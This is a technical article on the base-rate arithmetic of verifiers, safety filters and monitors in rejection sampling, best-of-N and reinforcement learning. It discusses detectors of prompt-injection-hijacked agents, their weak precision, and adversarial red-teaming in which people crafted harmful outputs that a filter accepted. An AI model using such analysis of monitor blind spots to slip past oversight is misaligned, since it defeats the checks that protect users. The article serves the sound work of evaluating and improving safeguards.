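# How False Positives in Verifiers and Monitors Limit the Safety Gained by Selecting and Filtering AI Outputs

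## Error rates, base rates and the arithmetic of screening

Developers of AI systems check what their models produce before anyone relies on it. The check may be a set of unit tests (small programs that run code and compare its results with the expected ones), a proof checker, a second language model acting as judge, or a classifier trained to recognize dangerous text. Almost every check lets through some outputs that it should stop and stops some that are fine. The rates of these two errors determine how much safety or accuracy a developer can gain by checking. Developers can calculate this gain with the same arithmetic that doctors use to interpret a screening test. People applied it to radio receivers, psychological tests and computer networks long before language models existed.

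Developers use checks in four ways. In rejection sampling, a program draws answers from a model one at a time and returns the first that the check accepts. In best-of-N, it draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical study of both methods, gives as examples DeepMind's AlphaCode, which used test cases to filter generated programs, and Anthropic's Claude 4, which used best-of-N in its "high compute" mode. In both methods the check is a verifier. The other two uses guard against harm. A filter blocks a request or a response before the user receives anything, and a monitor flags a model's suspicious behavior for review. Filters and monitors must raise few false alarms, because a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of its harmless traffic, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*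 (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) notes.

### Two errors and four outcomes

Call an output bad if the check ought to stop it, whether it is a wrong answer, a harmful response or an act of misbehavior, and good otherwise. Three numbers then describe the situation:

- *q*, the base rate, is the share of outputs that are bad before any check.
- *m*, the false accept rate, is the share of bad outputs that pass the check.
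- *a*, the false alarm rate, is the share of good outputs that the check rejects or flags.

Every output falls into one of four cells.

| | Passes the check | Rejected or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output (share *q*) | *qm*, missed | *q*(1 − *m*), caught |
| Good output (share 1 − *q*) | (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*), rightly passed | (1 − *q*)*a*, false alarm |

Both error rates are calculated along a row of the table, so a tester can estimate *m* from a set of bad outputs and *a* from a set of good ones without knowing how common either kind is in real use. The quantities that matter in use are calculated down a column. The remaining bad share is the fraction of passed outputs that are bad, and the flag precision is the fraction of flagged outputs that are bad. Calculating either one requires knowing *q*.

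### Two meanings of "false positive"

The usual name for one of these errors, "false positive", has opposite meanings in the two literatures. People who study verifiers treat a correct answer as the positive case. For Dorner and colleagues the false positive rate is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, likewise use the term for incorrect programs that pass their unit tests anyway. (These errors put a ceiling on resampling, because drawing more answers does not make the verifier any more discerning.)

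People who study monitors treat the harmful case as the positive one. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors of hijacked AI agents. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, and it is hijacked when an attacker redirects it with planted instructions. In their study, the false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that set off an alert.

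So "a false positive rate of 1%" means *m* = 1% for a verifier, which accepts 1% of wrong answers, and *a* = 1% for a monitor, which raises an alert on 1% of harmless sessions. The monitor's figure doesn't show what share of attacks it catches. The meaning of "precision" reverses in the same way.

| Term | Name in work on verifiers | Name in work on monitors |
|---|---|---|
| False accept rate, *m* | False positive rate | False negative rate or miss rate |
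| False alarm rate, *a* | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| Remaining bad share | One minus precision | One minus negative predictive value |
| Flag precision | Negative predictive value | Precision |

### From error rates to remaining risk

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds that an output is bad are the probability that it is bad divided by the probability that it is good, so before the check they are *q*/(1 − *q*). Among outputs that pass, the bad ones amount to *qm* and the good ones to (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

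$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{passed})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{passed})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{m}{1-a}$$

The same division in the other column gives the odds for flagged outputs:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flagged})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{flagged})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{1-m}{a}$$

In each formula, the first factor depends only on the traffic and the second only on the check. A check that passes bad and good outputs at the same rate has *m* = 1 − *a*, so the second factor is 1 and the result equals the first factor.

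When the false-alarm rate *a* is already small, *m*/(1 − *a*) is very nearly *m*, so cutting false alarms further barely changes the share of bad outputs among those that survive. In the formula for flags, though, *a* stands alone in the denominator, so a tenfold cut in false alarms raises the odds that a flag is right tenfold. A developer should therefore work on the miss rate *m* to get cleaner outputs, but should usually work on *a* to make flags worth reading.

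Dorner and colleagues derive the same relation for resampling, written as the accuracy of the accepted answers. If a model is wrong half the time, its odds of a bad answer are 1. A verifier with *m* = 10% and *a* = 1% lowers the odds among accepted answers to about 0.10, so about 9% of them are wrong.

### A million outputs

Now suppose harmful outputs are rare. A model produces a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, and a filter with the same error rates screens them all. It stops 90 of the harmful outputs and misses 10. It also stops 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, producing 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, a flag precision of 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 111 harmless outputs for each harmful one.

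Yet of the 989,911 outputs that pass, only 10 are harmful. That is about 1 in 100,000, where it had been 1 in 10,000. The risk in each delivered output has fallen almost exactly tenfold. The same filter under other base rates behaves like this:

| Base rate *q* | Harmful per million | Caught | False alarms | Flag precision | Remaining bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 1.1% |
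| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 0.010% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.0010% |

As bad outputs become rarer, flag precision falls from 91% to under 1%. The bad share among the remaining outputs stays at about a tenth of the base rate in every row, so filtering still reduces harm by about the same proportion.

Which of the two matters depends on what happens to a flagged output. A filter that blocks flagged outputs automatically achieves the full tenfold reduction at any precision, but it also blocks 1% of harmless outputs. A monitor achieves that reduction only if someone reviews the flagged outputs, so its benefit depends on how many the reviewers can handle.

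In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how the rarity of intrusions affects software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation gets 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are genuine. By then, he wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

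That conclusion holds for his scenario, in which one security officer with other duties has to respond to the alarms, but not for a system that acts on its own alarms. At the same false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, automatic blocking would stop every intrusion and 0.1% of legitimate events, which many operators might accept.

Axelsson also noticed that when intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm almost guarantees the absence of an intrusion with practically any detector. In the example of the million outputs, an output that passes the filter is harmless with probability 99.999%, but nearly all of that figure comes from the base rate, since the probability was already 99.99% before filtering. A fairer measure of the filter is the ratio between the risk before filtering, 0.01%, and the risk after it, 0.001%.

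Psychologists had faced the problem of rare conditions decades earlier. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) wanted clinical tests that sort patients into diagnoses to yield more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. A later paper, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, reports that Meehl and Rosen had seen colleagues confuse the probability of a sign given a diagnosis with the probability of the diagnosis given the sign.

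The filter fails badly by that standard. It makes 10,009 errors, while passing all million outputs unread would produce only 100. The filter can still be justified because the two kinds of error do different amounts of damage. It prevents 90 harmful outputs but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worth having if a harmful output does more than about 111 times the damage of a false alarm. Instructions for making a weapon easily meet that condition, but a mildly rude reply probably doesn't.

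### Precision in published tests

Meehl and Rosen also complained that test developers virtually never reported base rates, and the complaint still applies. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied the share. Precision measured on such a sample has little to do with precision in use. For example, in the test data for *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent runs were failures, and precision came out near 97% to 99%. One of the paper's detectors catches 63% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%. Its expected precision would be 25% if one run in twenty failed and 6% if one in a hundred did. The simplest remedy is to recalculate precision for a stated base rate, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark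 for monitors meant to predict misconduct, does.

One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier), catches 77% of hijacked sessions and flags 19% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, its flag precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. With the same rates, the formula for outputs that pass gives a hijacked share of about 0.6% among unflagged sessions, down from 2%. Abbasi and colleagues audit finished sessions, so a flag alone undoes no damage. A system that used the same score to stop sessions in progress could perhaps achieve this reduction, but it would also stop nearly a fifth of harmless sessions.

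All of this assumes that *m* and *a* stay fixed while *q* changes, but they may not. The same detector flags 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if they are all hard negatives. So *a* depends on the mix of harmless outputs as well as on the check, and *m* can likewise change with the kind of harmful output.

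### Thresholds and the ROC curve

So far *m* and *a* have been fixed properties of a check. But many checks produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output counts as suspicious. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The theory of this choice comes from electrical engineering. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. According to Acoustics Today (2021), the work came from the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan and soon spread to the psychology of perception. They evaluated receivers with the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, which plots the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm as the threshold changes. *The history of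 the ROC curve* (Huijzer.xyz, 2024) found no evidence for the common claim that the curve originated with radar operators in the Second World War. The earliest uses of the name it found are in 1953 reports by the same three engineers.

The textbook model, which Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out, assumes that scores follow a bell curve for each class and that both curves have the same spread. The distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"), and it summarizes how well the score separates the classes. Let good outputs have suspicion scores with mean 0 and harmful ones with mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold *t* then gives

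$$a = 1-\Phi(t), \qquad m = \Phi(t-3)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. With 100 harmful outputs in a million, four thresholds give the following results.

| Threshold *t* | False alarm rate *a* | False accept rate *m* | Flags per million | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 500,000 | 0.02% |
| 1.28 | 10% | 4% | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 25% | 10,100 | 0.7% |
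| 3.09 | 0.1% | 54% | 1,050 | 4% |

Three standard deviations is a wide separation, and still no row looks comfortable. To bring the flags down to about a thousand, the operator has to let more than half of the harmful outputs through, and 96% of the remaining flags are false. (The filter of the earlier example, with *m* = 10% and *a* = 1%, needs a separation of 3.6.)

Landy gives the rule for choosing among thresholds. Compute how many times likelier the observed score is for a harmful output than for a good one, and flag the output if that ratio exceeds the odds that an output is good, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. In the bell-curve model this works out to

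$$t=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\!\left[\frac{1-q}{q}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right]$$

If both errors are equally bad and 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, the best threshold is about 4.6. At that setting the check almost never raises a false alarm but misses 94% of harmful outputs. As Meehl and Rosen pointed out, flagging almost nothing produces the fewest errors when the base rate is this low. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that offsets the rarity of harmful outputs, so the threshold drops to 1.5 and both error rates are about 7%. Landy illustrates this conflict with airport baggage screening, where the rarity of bombs favors a high threshold and the harm from missing one favors a low threshold. He adds that people seem poor at finding the best threshold when the odds are far from even.

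The ROC curve shows all of these settings on one plot. Monitor researchers plot the share of bad outputs caught, 1 − *m*, against *a*. Verifier researchers plot the share of good answers accepted, 1 − *a*, against *m*, which gives a mirror image of the same curve. Random guessing gives the diagonal, and a better score bends the curve toward the top left corner. The area under the curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. It is 50% for random guessing, 100% for perfect ranking and about 98% for the model in the table.

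The detector that scored 98% misses more than half of harmful outputs at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The area under the curve (AUROC) averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, and like *m* and *a* it doesn't depend on the base rate. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a published monitoring prompt, on two different language models and tested both versions on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.930 and 0.934. But under the prompt's own rule for raising an alert, one version flagged 17% of harmless runs and the other flagged under 4%. At a 2% attack rate, the first would have a precision of about 10% and the second 32%.

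Landy notes that the bell curves for the two classes may also have different spreads, and the difference matters most in the tails. Suppose the harmful scores in the table had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, because some harmful outputs look innocent. The AUROC would fall from 98% to 91%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the check would catch almost the same share of harmful outputs. But a check strict enough to reject half of all good outputs would pass 7% of harmful ones instead of 0.1%.

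## Resampling until a verifier accepts

In rejection sampling, or resampling for short, a program discards each output that the verifier rejects and draws another until one passes or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

Resampling checks each output once, so an output accepted after nine rejections has passed no more checks than one accepted on the first draw. The verifier accepts a bad output on the tenth draw with the same probability *m* as on the first. Protection would compound if the program instead ran ten checks with independent errors on a single output, because a bad output would then pass all ten with probability *m*¹⁰.

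### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that the draws are independent and that *q*, *m* and *a* stay the same from one draw to the next. A draw is bad and passes with probability *qm*, and it is good and passes with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*). The chance that it passes at all is the sum:

$$s = qm + (1-q)(1-a)$$

The program reaches attempt *k* only after *k* − 1 rejections, which happens with probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1). Multiplying this by (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) gives the chance of returning a good output at attempt *k*, and adding up the first *N* attempts gives

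$$P(\text{good output within } N \text{ attempts})=\frac{(1-q)(1-a)}{s}\times\left[1-(1-s)^N\right]$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a program that draws all *N* outputs together and picks one at random from those that pass. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one output passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The fraction in front of it is the ceiling, and drawing more outputs can't raise it because it doesn't contain *N*. This ceiling equals one minus the share of bad outputs among those that pass a single check, as given by Bayes' rule.

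If a model is wrong 80% of the time and the verifier has *m* = 5% and *a* = 10%, then *s* is 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22, and the ceiling is 0.18/0.22, or about 82%. The last column of the table shows how often a verifier with the same false alarm rate but no false accepts would deliver a good output.

| Attempts allowed | Good output returned | Bad output returned | Nothing returned | Good output returned if *m* were 0 |
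|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 78% | 18% |
| 2 | 32% | 7% | 61% | 33% |
| 5 | 58% | 13% | 29% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 86% |
| 20 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 98% |
| No limit | 82% | 18% | 0% | 100% |

With one or two attempts, the imperfect verifier does almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer, because, as Iyengar shows, the gap between them can't exceed *N* times *m*. A developer who tries the loop with two attempts will see a steep improvement and little sign of the ceiling. By twenty attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are bad outputs that the verifier accepted, which more attempts can't remove.

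### Error rates for a target reliability

The ceiling formula also works backwards. If a developer can tolerate a remaining bad share of ε, the verifier needs

$$m \le (1-a)\times\frac{1-q}{q}\times\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For the model that is wrong 80% of the time, 99.9% accuracy requires *m* of about 0.0002, which means accepting about one in every 4,400 wrong answers. The verifier in the table accepts one in 20. Eliminating false alarms would raise the ceiling only from 82% to 83%, but halving *m* would raise it to 90%.

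A small *q* does not necessarily make the target easier to reach, because targets for rare harms are usually stricter. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and a developer wants 1 in 100 million, the check has to reduce the risk 10,000-fold. If false alarms are few, this requires an *m* of about 1 in 10,000. The filter in the earlier example, with *m* = 10%, lowers the risk only to about 1 in 100,000, however often the program redraws.

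### Why false alarms are cheap

When a verifier wrongly rejects a good output, the program discards it and draws another. The expected number of draws is 1/*s*, as Dorner and colleagues note, so for mostly harmless traffic it is close to 1/(1 − *a*). A false accept ends the loop and delivers a bad output. The developer can therefore set a threshold that rejects more good outputs than would be tolerable in a filter that only blocks.

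The bell-curve score from the previous section, with a separation of three standard deviations, shows how much this buys.

| Threshold | False alarm rate *a* | Average draws per output | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 1.01 | 4-fold |
| 1.28 | 10% | 1.1 | 21-fold |
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 370-fold |
| −1.28 | 90% | 10 | about 10,000-fold |

Rejecting half of all good outputs doubles the number of draws per output and cuts harm by a factor of 370. Rejecting nine tenths of them would reach the target of 1 in 100 million, with ten draws per output.

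The bottom of this table depends heavily on the far tail of the bell curve, though. With the wider spread of harmful scores from the previous section, the reduction is only about 7.5-fold at a threshold of 0 and about 6-fold at the stricter −1.28. With that spread, tightening the threshold past some point removes good outputs faster than harmful ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the ROC curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily flatter from left to right. A developer would have to check whether the curve is concave for the score in use.

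Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, built a safety filter on this principle. Their generator continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier was meant to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. They looked for the strictest threshold at which human raters would barely notice a loss of story quality. At the threshold they chose, their final classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless snippets and missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones in a test set of 100,033. The filter reduced the share of injurious snippets from about 2.4% to about 0.003%, a 900-fold reduction, although two misses are too few to estimate that figure precisely. Raters preferred the filtered text to the unfiltered text 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

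Those miss rates apply to ordinary text. When contractors tried to write injurious snippets that the final classifier would accept, with software suggesting word changes, they needed an average of 26 minutes for each success. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that much of the reliability came from being able to set a strict threshold with little harm to story quality, which may not be possible in open-ended tasks. A story has many acceptable next sentences, so losing a quarter of them matters little, but a hard technical question may have only one good answer, which a strict threshold could reject.

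A more recent system discards outputs on much weaker evidence. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. Each vote on each move was a separate model call. The system threw away any response that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Responses longer than about 700 tokens were right around 90% of the time, so most rejections for length were false alarms. But shorter responses were wrong only about once in a thousand, and replacing a rejected response took one short call. The paper gives the total cost as proportional to 1/*v*, where *v* is the share of responses that survive. The system also took votes among the surviving responses, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

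### When false alarms become expensive

All this assumes that another draw is available. Iyengar analyzed a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with a language model judging its patches. When the agent had only one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that the judge scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches. Iyengar proposes using no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

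Redrawing also takes time. At *a* = 50%, a request needs two draws on average, but about one in a thousand needs more than ten, and that user waits for all of them. A program can shorten the wait by drawing several outputs in parallel, but then it generates some that it never needs. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted output was about as successful as using the whole budget and saved 5% to 25% of that budget.

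It is worse when the verifier rejects every good answer to a question. If a filter rejects any text that names a drug, no useful answer to a question about dosage will pass, however many times the model resamples. The false alarm rate for that question is 100%, whatever the average rate on other questions, and only evasive or wrong answers can pass. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could reject every correct solution to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

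Some prompts make nearly every output look suspicious, so they use up a disproportionate share of the draws. This probably explains why the classifiers in the story experiment rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50% to 60% of the continuations proposed during resampling. Suppose nine prompts in ten have a pass rate of 80% and the tenth has a pass rate of 10%. A random continuation then fails 27% of the time. But the difficult prompts need ten draws each on average and the others need 1.25, so 53% of all draws end in rejection.

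On such prompts, redrawing can also be more dangerous than refusing. A filter that blocks a rejected output and stops delivers a bad output with probability *qm*. A program that redraws without limit delivers one with probability *qm*/*s*, which is larger. For ordinary prompts *s* is near 1 and the difference is negligible. But consider a request to which every answer is harmful, and a filter that misses 10% of them. One attempt followed by a refusal delivers harm 10% of the time, ten attempts deliver it 65% of the time, and unlimited attempts always do. A safety filter that resamples therefore needs a small limit on attempts and a refusal at the end. (Ziegler and colleagues allowed 100 attempts, and counted any failure to produce an accepted continuation as a loss in the quality comparison.)

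### Easy tasks finish early

The ceiling formula holds for one task, or for many tasks of equal difficulty. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers even the chance of drawing at least one correct answer in repeated tries. In the data that Iyengar used, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

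Difficulty also changes the meaning of a late acceptance. The loop finishes easy tasks quickly, so the tasks still running after several rejections are mostly hard ones, on which the model produces more wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of task, using numbers they observed for another small model on a coding benchmark. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the generator solves them 87% of the time. It solves the hard ones 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. After each rejection, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the task is hard:

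| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Wrong share if the verifier accepts | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 83% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 97% | 58% | 0.72 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62% | 0.62 |
| Much later | 100% | 63% | 0.60 |

The verifier's error rates are the same in every row. Only the mix of tasks changes, and by the third attempt an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

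Average error rates therefore overestimate the ceiling on accuracy. Putting the averages for this mix of tasks into the formula gives 84%, which is the accuracy of answers accepted on the first attempt. If the program resamples until every task has an accepted answer, 96% of the easy tasks and 37% of the hard ones end up with correct answers, and overall accuracy is 72%.

The last column of the table shows why the best number of attempts can be finite even when computing is free. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −*c*, and returning nothing is worth 0. Another attempt is worth making only if its chance of yielding a correct answer exceeds *c* times its chance of yielding a wrong one that passes. The break-even value of *c* is the first chance divided by the second. If all tasks were equally hard, this ratio would be the same at every attempt, so the developer should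 either continue forever or never start. When difficulty varies, the ratio falls with each attempt. At *c* = 1, the second attempt is worth making but the third isn't. At *c* = 2 the program should stop after one attempt, and at *c* = 10 it shouldn't try at all. If *c* is below 0.6, more attempts always help.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern when they replayed real samples on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the reward for a correct one, the optimum was five attempts or fewer for four models. This optimum depends on being able to return no answer, because a developer who must answer every task can't avoid the hard ones by stopping early.

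The same selection affects training data, because developers often sample many solutions to each problem, keep those that pass a check, and train a model on them. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the probability that a passing solution is flawed and finds that, as the ceiling formula implies, this probability doesn't depend on the number of samples. But taking more samples also produces passing solutions to problems where passes are so rare that a few samples would have produced none. Flawed solutions to problems beyond the model's ability then enter the training set.

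### Verifiers that accept almost nothing wrong

If *m* is zero, the ceiling is 100% and the only remaining concern is how much sampling is needed. The standard example is a proof checker, which confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues treat it as an "oracle". They consider its false alarms, including proofs that it can't finish checking in time, a lesser problem because the generator can try again.

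Testing an answer at more points lowers *m* but doesn't bring it to zero. *Grading the Graders* (2026) examines checks that test an answer at a finite set of points. Such a check can refute an answer by finding a point where it fails, but it can't prove an answer correct, because the failure may lie between the points. In a run on 20 problems, all three wrong answers that passed did so because the sample didn't include the case that would have exposed the error.

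Even a flawless proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, which someone had to translate from the original question. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in ascending order but not to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. If 2% of statements are mistranslated, about 2% of accepted results may answer the wrong question. Redrawing proofs won't change that, because every draw for a task uses the same statement. A misstatement that makes the theorem easier is especially likely to get through, since the loop will find a proof quickly. One that makes the theorem false does less damage, because the loop runs out of attempts without accepting a proof.

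### Training a model on the verifier's verdicts

Developers also use verifiers as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that rewarded outputs become more likely. Dorner and colleagues prove that one common form of this training leads to the same place as resampling. Let *g*₀ be the original model and *g* the trained one. The reward *r*(*x*) is 1 if the verifier's score for output *x* reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the *g* that maximizes

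$$\mathbb{E}_{g}[r(X)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g_0)$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has a simple form:

$$g(x)\propto g_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the weight of every output that passes the check by e^(1/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged. As β approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so the share of outputs that fail the check approaches zero. The outputs that pass keep their original proportions to one another, including the proportion of good to bad, so the limiting distribution is the same one that resampling produces.

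In the running example, the original model is right 20% of the time. The best trained model is right 37% of the time at β = 1, 80% at β = 0.2, and 82% in the limit. The trained model produces in one draw what the loop produces in 4.5 on average, but training does not raise the 82% ceiling. Dorner and colleagues offer their proof as an explanation for Xiong and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuning a model to imitate its own accepted outputs can compete with reinforcement learning.

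Real training may not end at this limit. With no penalty, any mixture of accepted outputs gets the maximum reward, so the model could end up producing mostly good outputs or mostly bad ones.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. In its model of reinforcement learning with noisy verifiers, wrong answers eventually disappear if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (1 − *a* > *m*). Under that condition, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise agreed with the predicted boundary.

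The two results rest on different assumptions about the verifier's errors. If the errors are random, every kind of wrong answer sometimes fails, so it receives less reward on average than a correct one and gradually becomes less common. If the score and threshold are fixed, a particular wrong answer either always passes or never does. One that always passes receives as much reward as a correct answer, so selection does not make it less common. Unit tests usually behave this second way, because rerunning the same tests on the same program gives the same verdict, so the ceiling is the safer guide for them.

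### Staying close to the original model

Resampling changes the distribution of outputs, and a developer may want to limit the change, for example to save draws. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study what a verifier can achieve under such a limit. They treat sampling as a problem of moving probability from the original model's outputs to better ones, with a cost for each bit of probability moved. Their limit, which they call a coverage constraint, is

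$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\left[\frac{g(x)}{g_0(x)}\right]\le B$$

At *B* = 1 no change is possible, and larger values allow more change. Plain resampling multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/*s*, so the average ratio is also 1/*s*, which equals the expected number of draws. Plain resampling exceeds the limit whenever *B* is below 1/*s*, which is 4.5 in the running example.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a sampler that respects the limit by sometimes returning an output that the verifier rejected. They compare it with an ideal sampler that knows which outputs are good and obeys the same limit. The ideal sampler's accuracy is

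$$\min\left\{1,\;(1-q)+\sqrt{q(1-q)(B-1)}\right\}$$

For the model that is wrong 80% of the time, the ideal sampler's outputs are 60% correct at *B* = 2, compared with 53% for the sampler with the imperfect verifier. At *B* = 5, the ideal sampler reaches 100%, while the real one is at its ceiling of 82%. In the transport regime, the gap grows as *B* increases because the ideal sampler gains more from the looser limit. In the saturation regime, neither sampler can improve, and the gap equals the share of the real sampler's outputs that are still wrong, here 18%.

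Between these regimes the gap can move either way. With a strict verifier, which passes fewer outputs than are good, the ideal sampler reaches 100% while the real one can still improve, so the gap grows and then shrinks. If *a* is 50% in the running example, the gap peaks at 38 percentage points when *B* is 5 and falls to 29 by the time *B* is about 7. Mukherjee and colleagues call this the policy improvement regime. Their experiments with the open Qwen models followed the predicted curves. However, the sampler needs to know the pass rate *s*, which a developer would have to estimate.

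The limit saves computation. At *B* = 2, the proposed sampler needs 2.9 draws on average instead of 4.5. But it saves those draws by delivering outputs that the filter has rejected, so the saving isn't worthwhile for a safety filter.

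## Best-of-N selection by score

Resampling needs a threshold that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, but best-of-N needs only a ranking. The winner is the output with the highest score, or the lowest if the score measures suspicion. *N* therefore determines how strict the selection is, as well as how much compute it takes. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. If *u* is the share of the model's outputs that score below the winner, then *u* has the probability density *N*·*u*^(*N*−1), which concentrates near 1 as *N* grows. With 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. With thousands of draws, accuracy depends on a part of the score distribution so small that it hardly affects the AUROC.

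### Accuracy from the ROC curve

Dorner and colleagues prove that for any one prompt, the accuracy of best-of-N depends only on the base rate and the ROC curve. Let *a*(*m*) be the false alarm rate at the threshold where the false accept rate is *m*. In the notation used here, their formula becomes

$$P(\text{winner is bad})=qN\int_0^1\big[\,q(1-m)+(1-q)\,a(m)\,\big]^{N-1}dm$$

Any of the *N* draws could be a bad winner, which gives the factor *qN*. The variable *m* is the share of bad outputs that would score better than this winner. The bracket is the chance that one other draw scores worse, and all *N* − 1 others must score worse for the bad output to win. With a perfect score, *a*(*m*) is zero everywhere and the expression equals *q*^*N*, the chance that every draw is bad.

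For two draws, the formula reduces to something much simpler. Accuracy rises by

$$q(1-q)(2\times\text{AUROC}-1)$$

so the rest of the ROC curve's shape makes no difference. If a model is wrong 80% of the time, a score with an AUROC of 75% raises accuracy from 20% to 28%, and a perfect score would raise it to 36%. The AUROC has to come from comparisons between outputs for the same prompt, because those are the only comparisons that the program makes. Pooling many tasks can exaggerate it. On a benchmark of software issues, Iyengar measured 0.79 for the pooled scores and 0.75 within tasks.

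For very large *N*, the bracket raised to the power *N* − 1 is negligible except where *m* is close to zero, at the strictest thresholds. The odds of a bad winner then approach

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\times\lim_{m\to 0}\frac{m}{1-a(m)}$$

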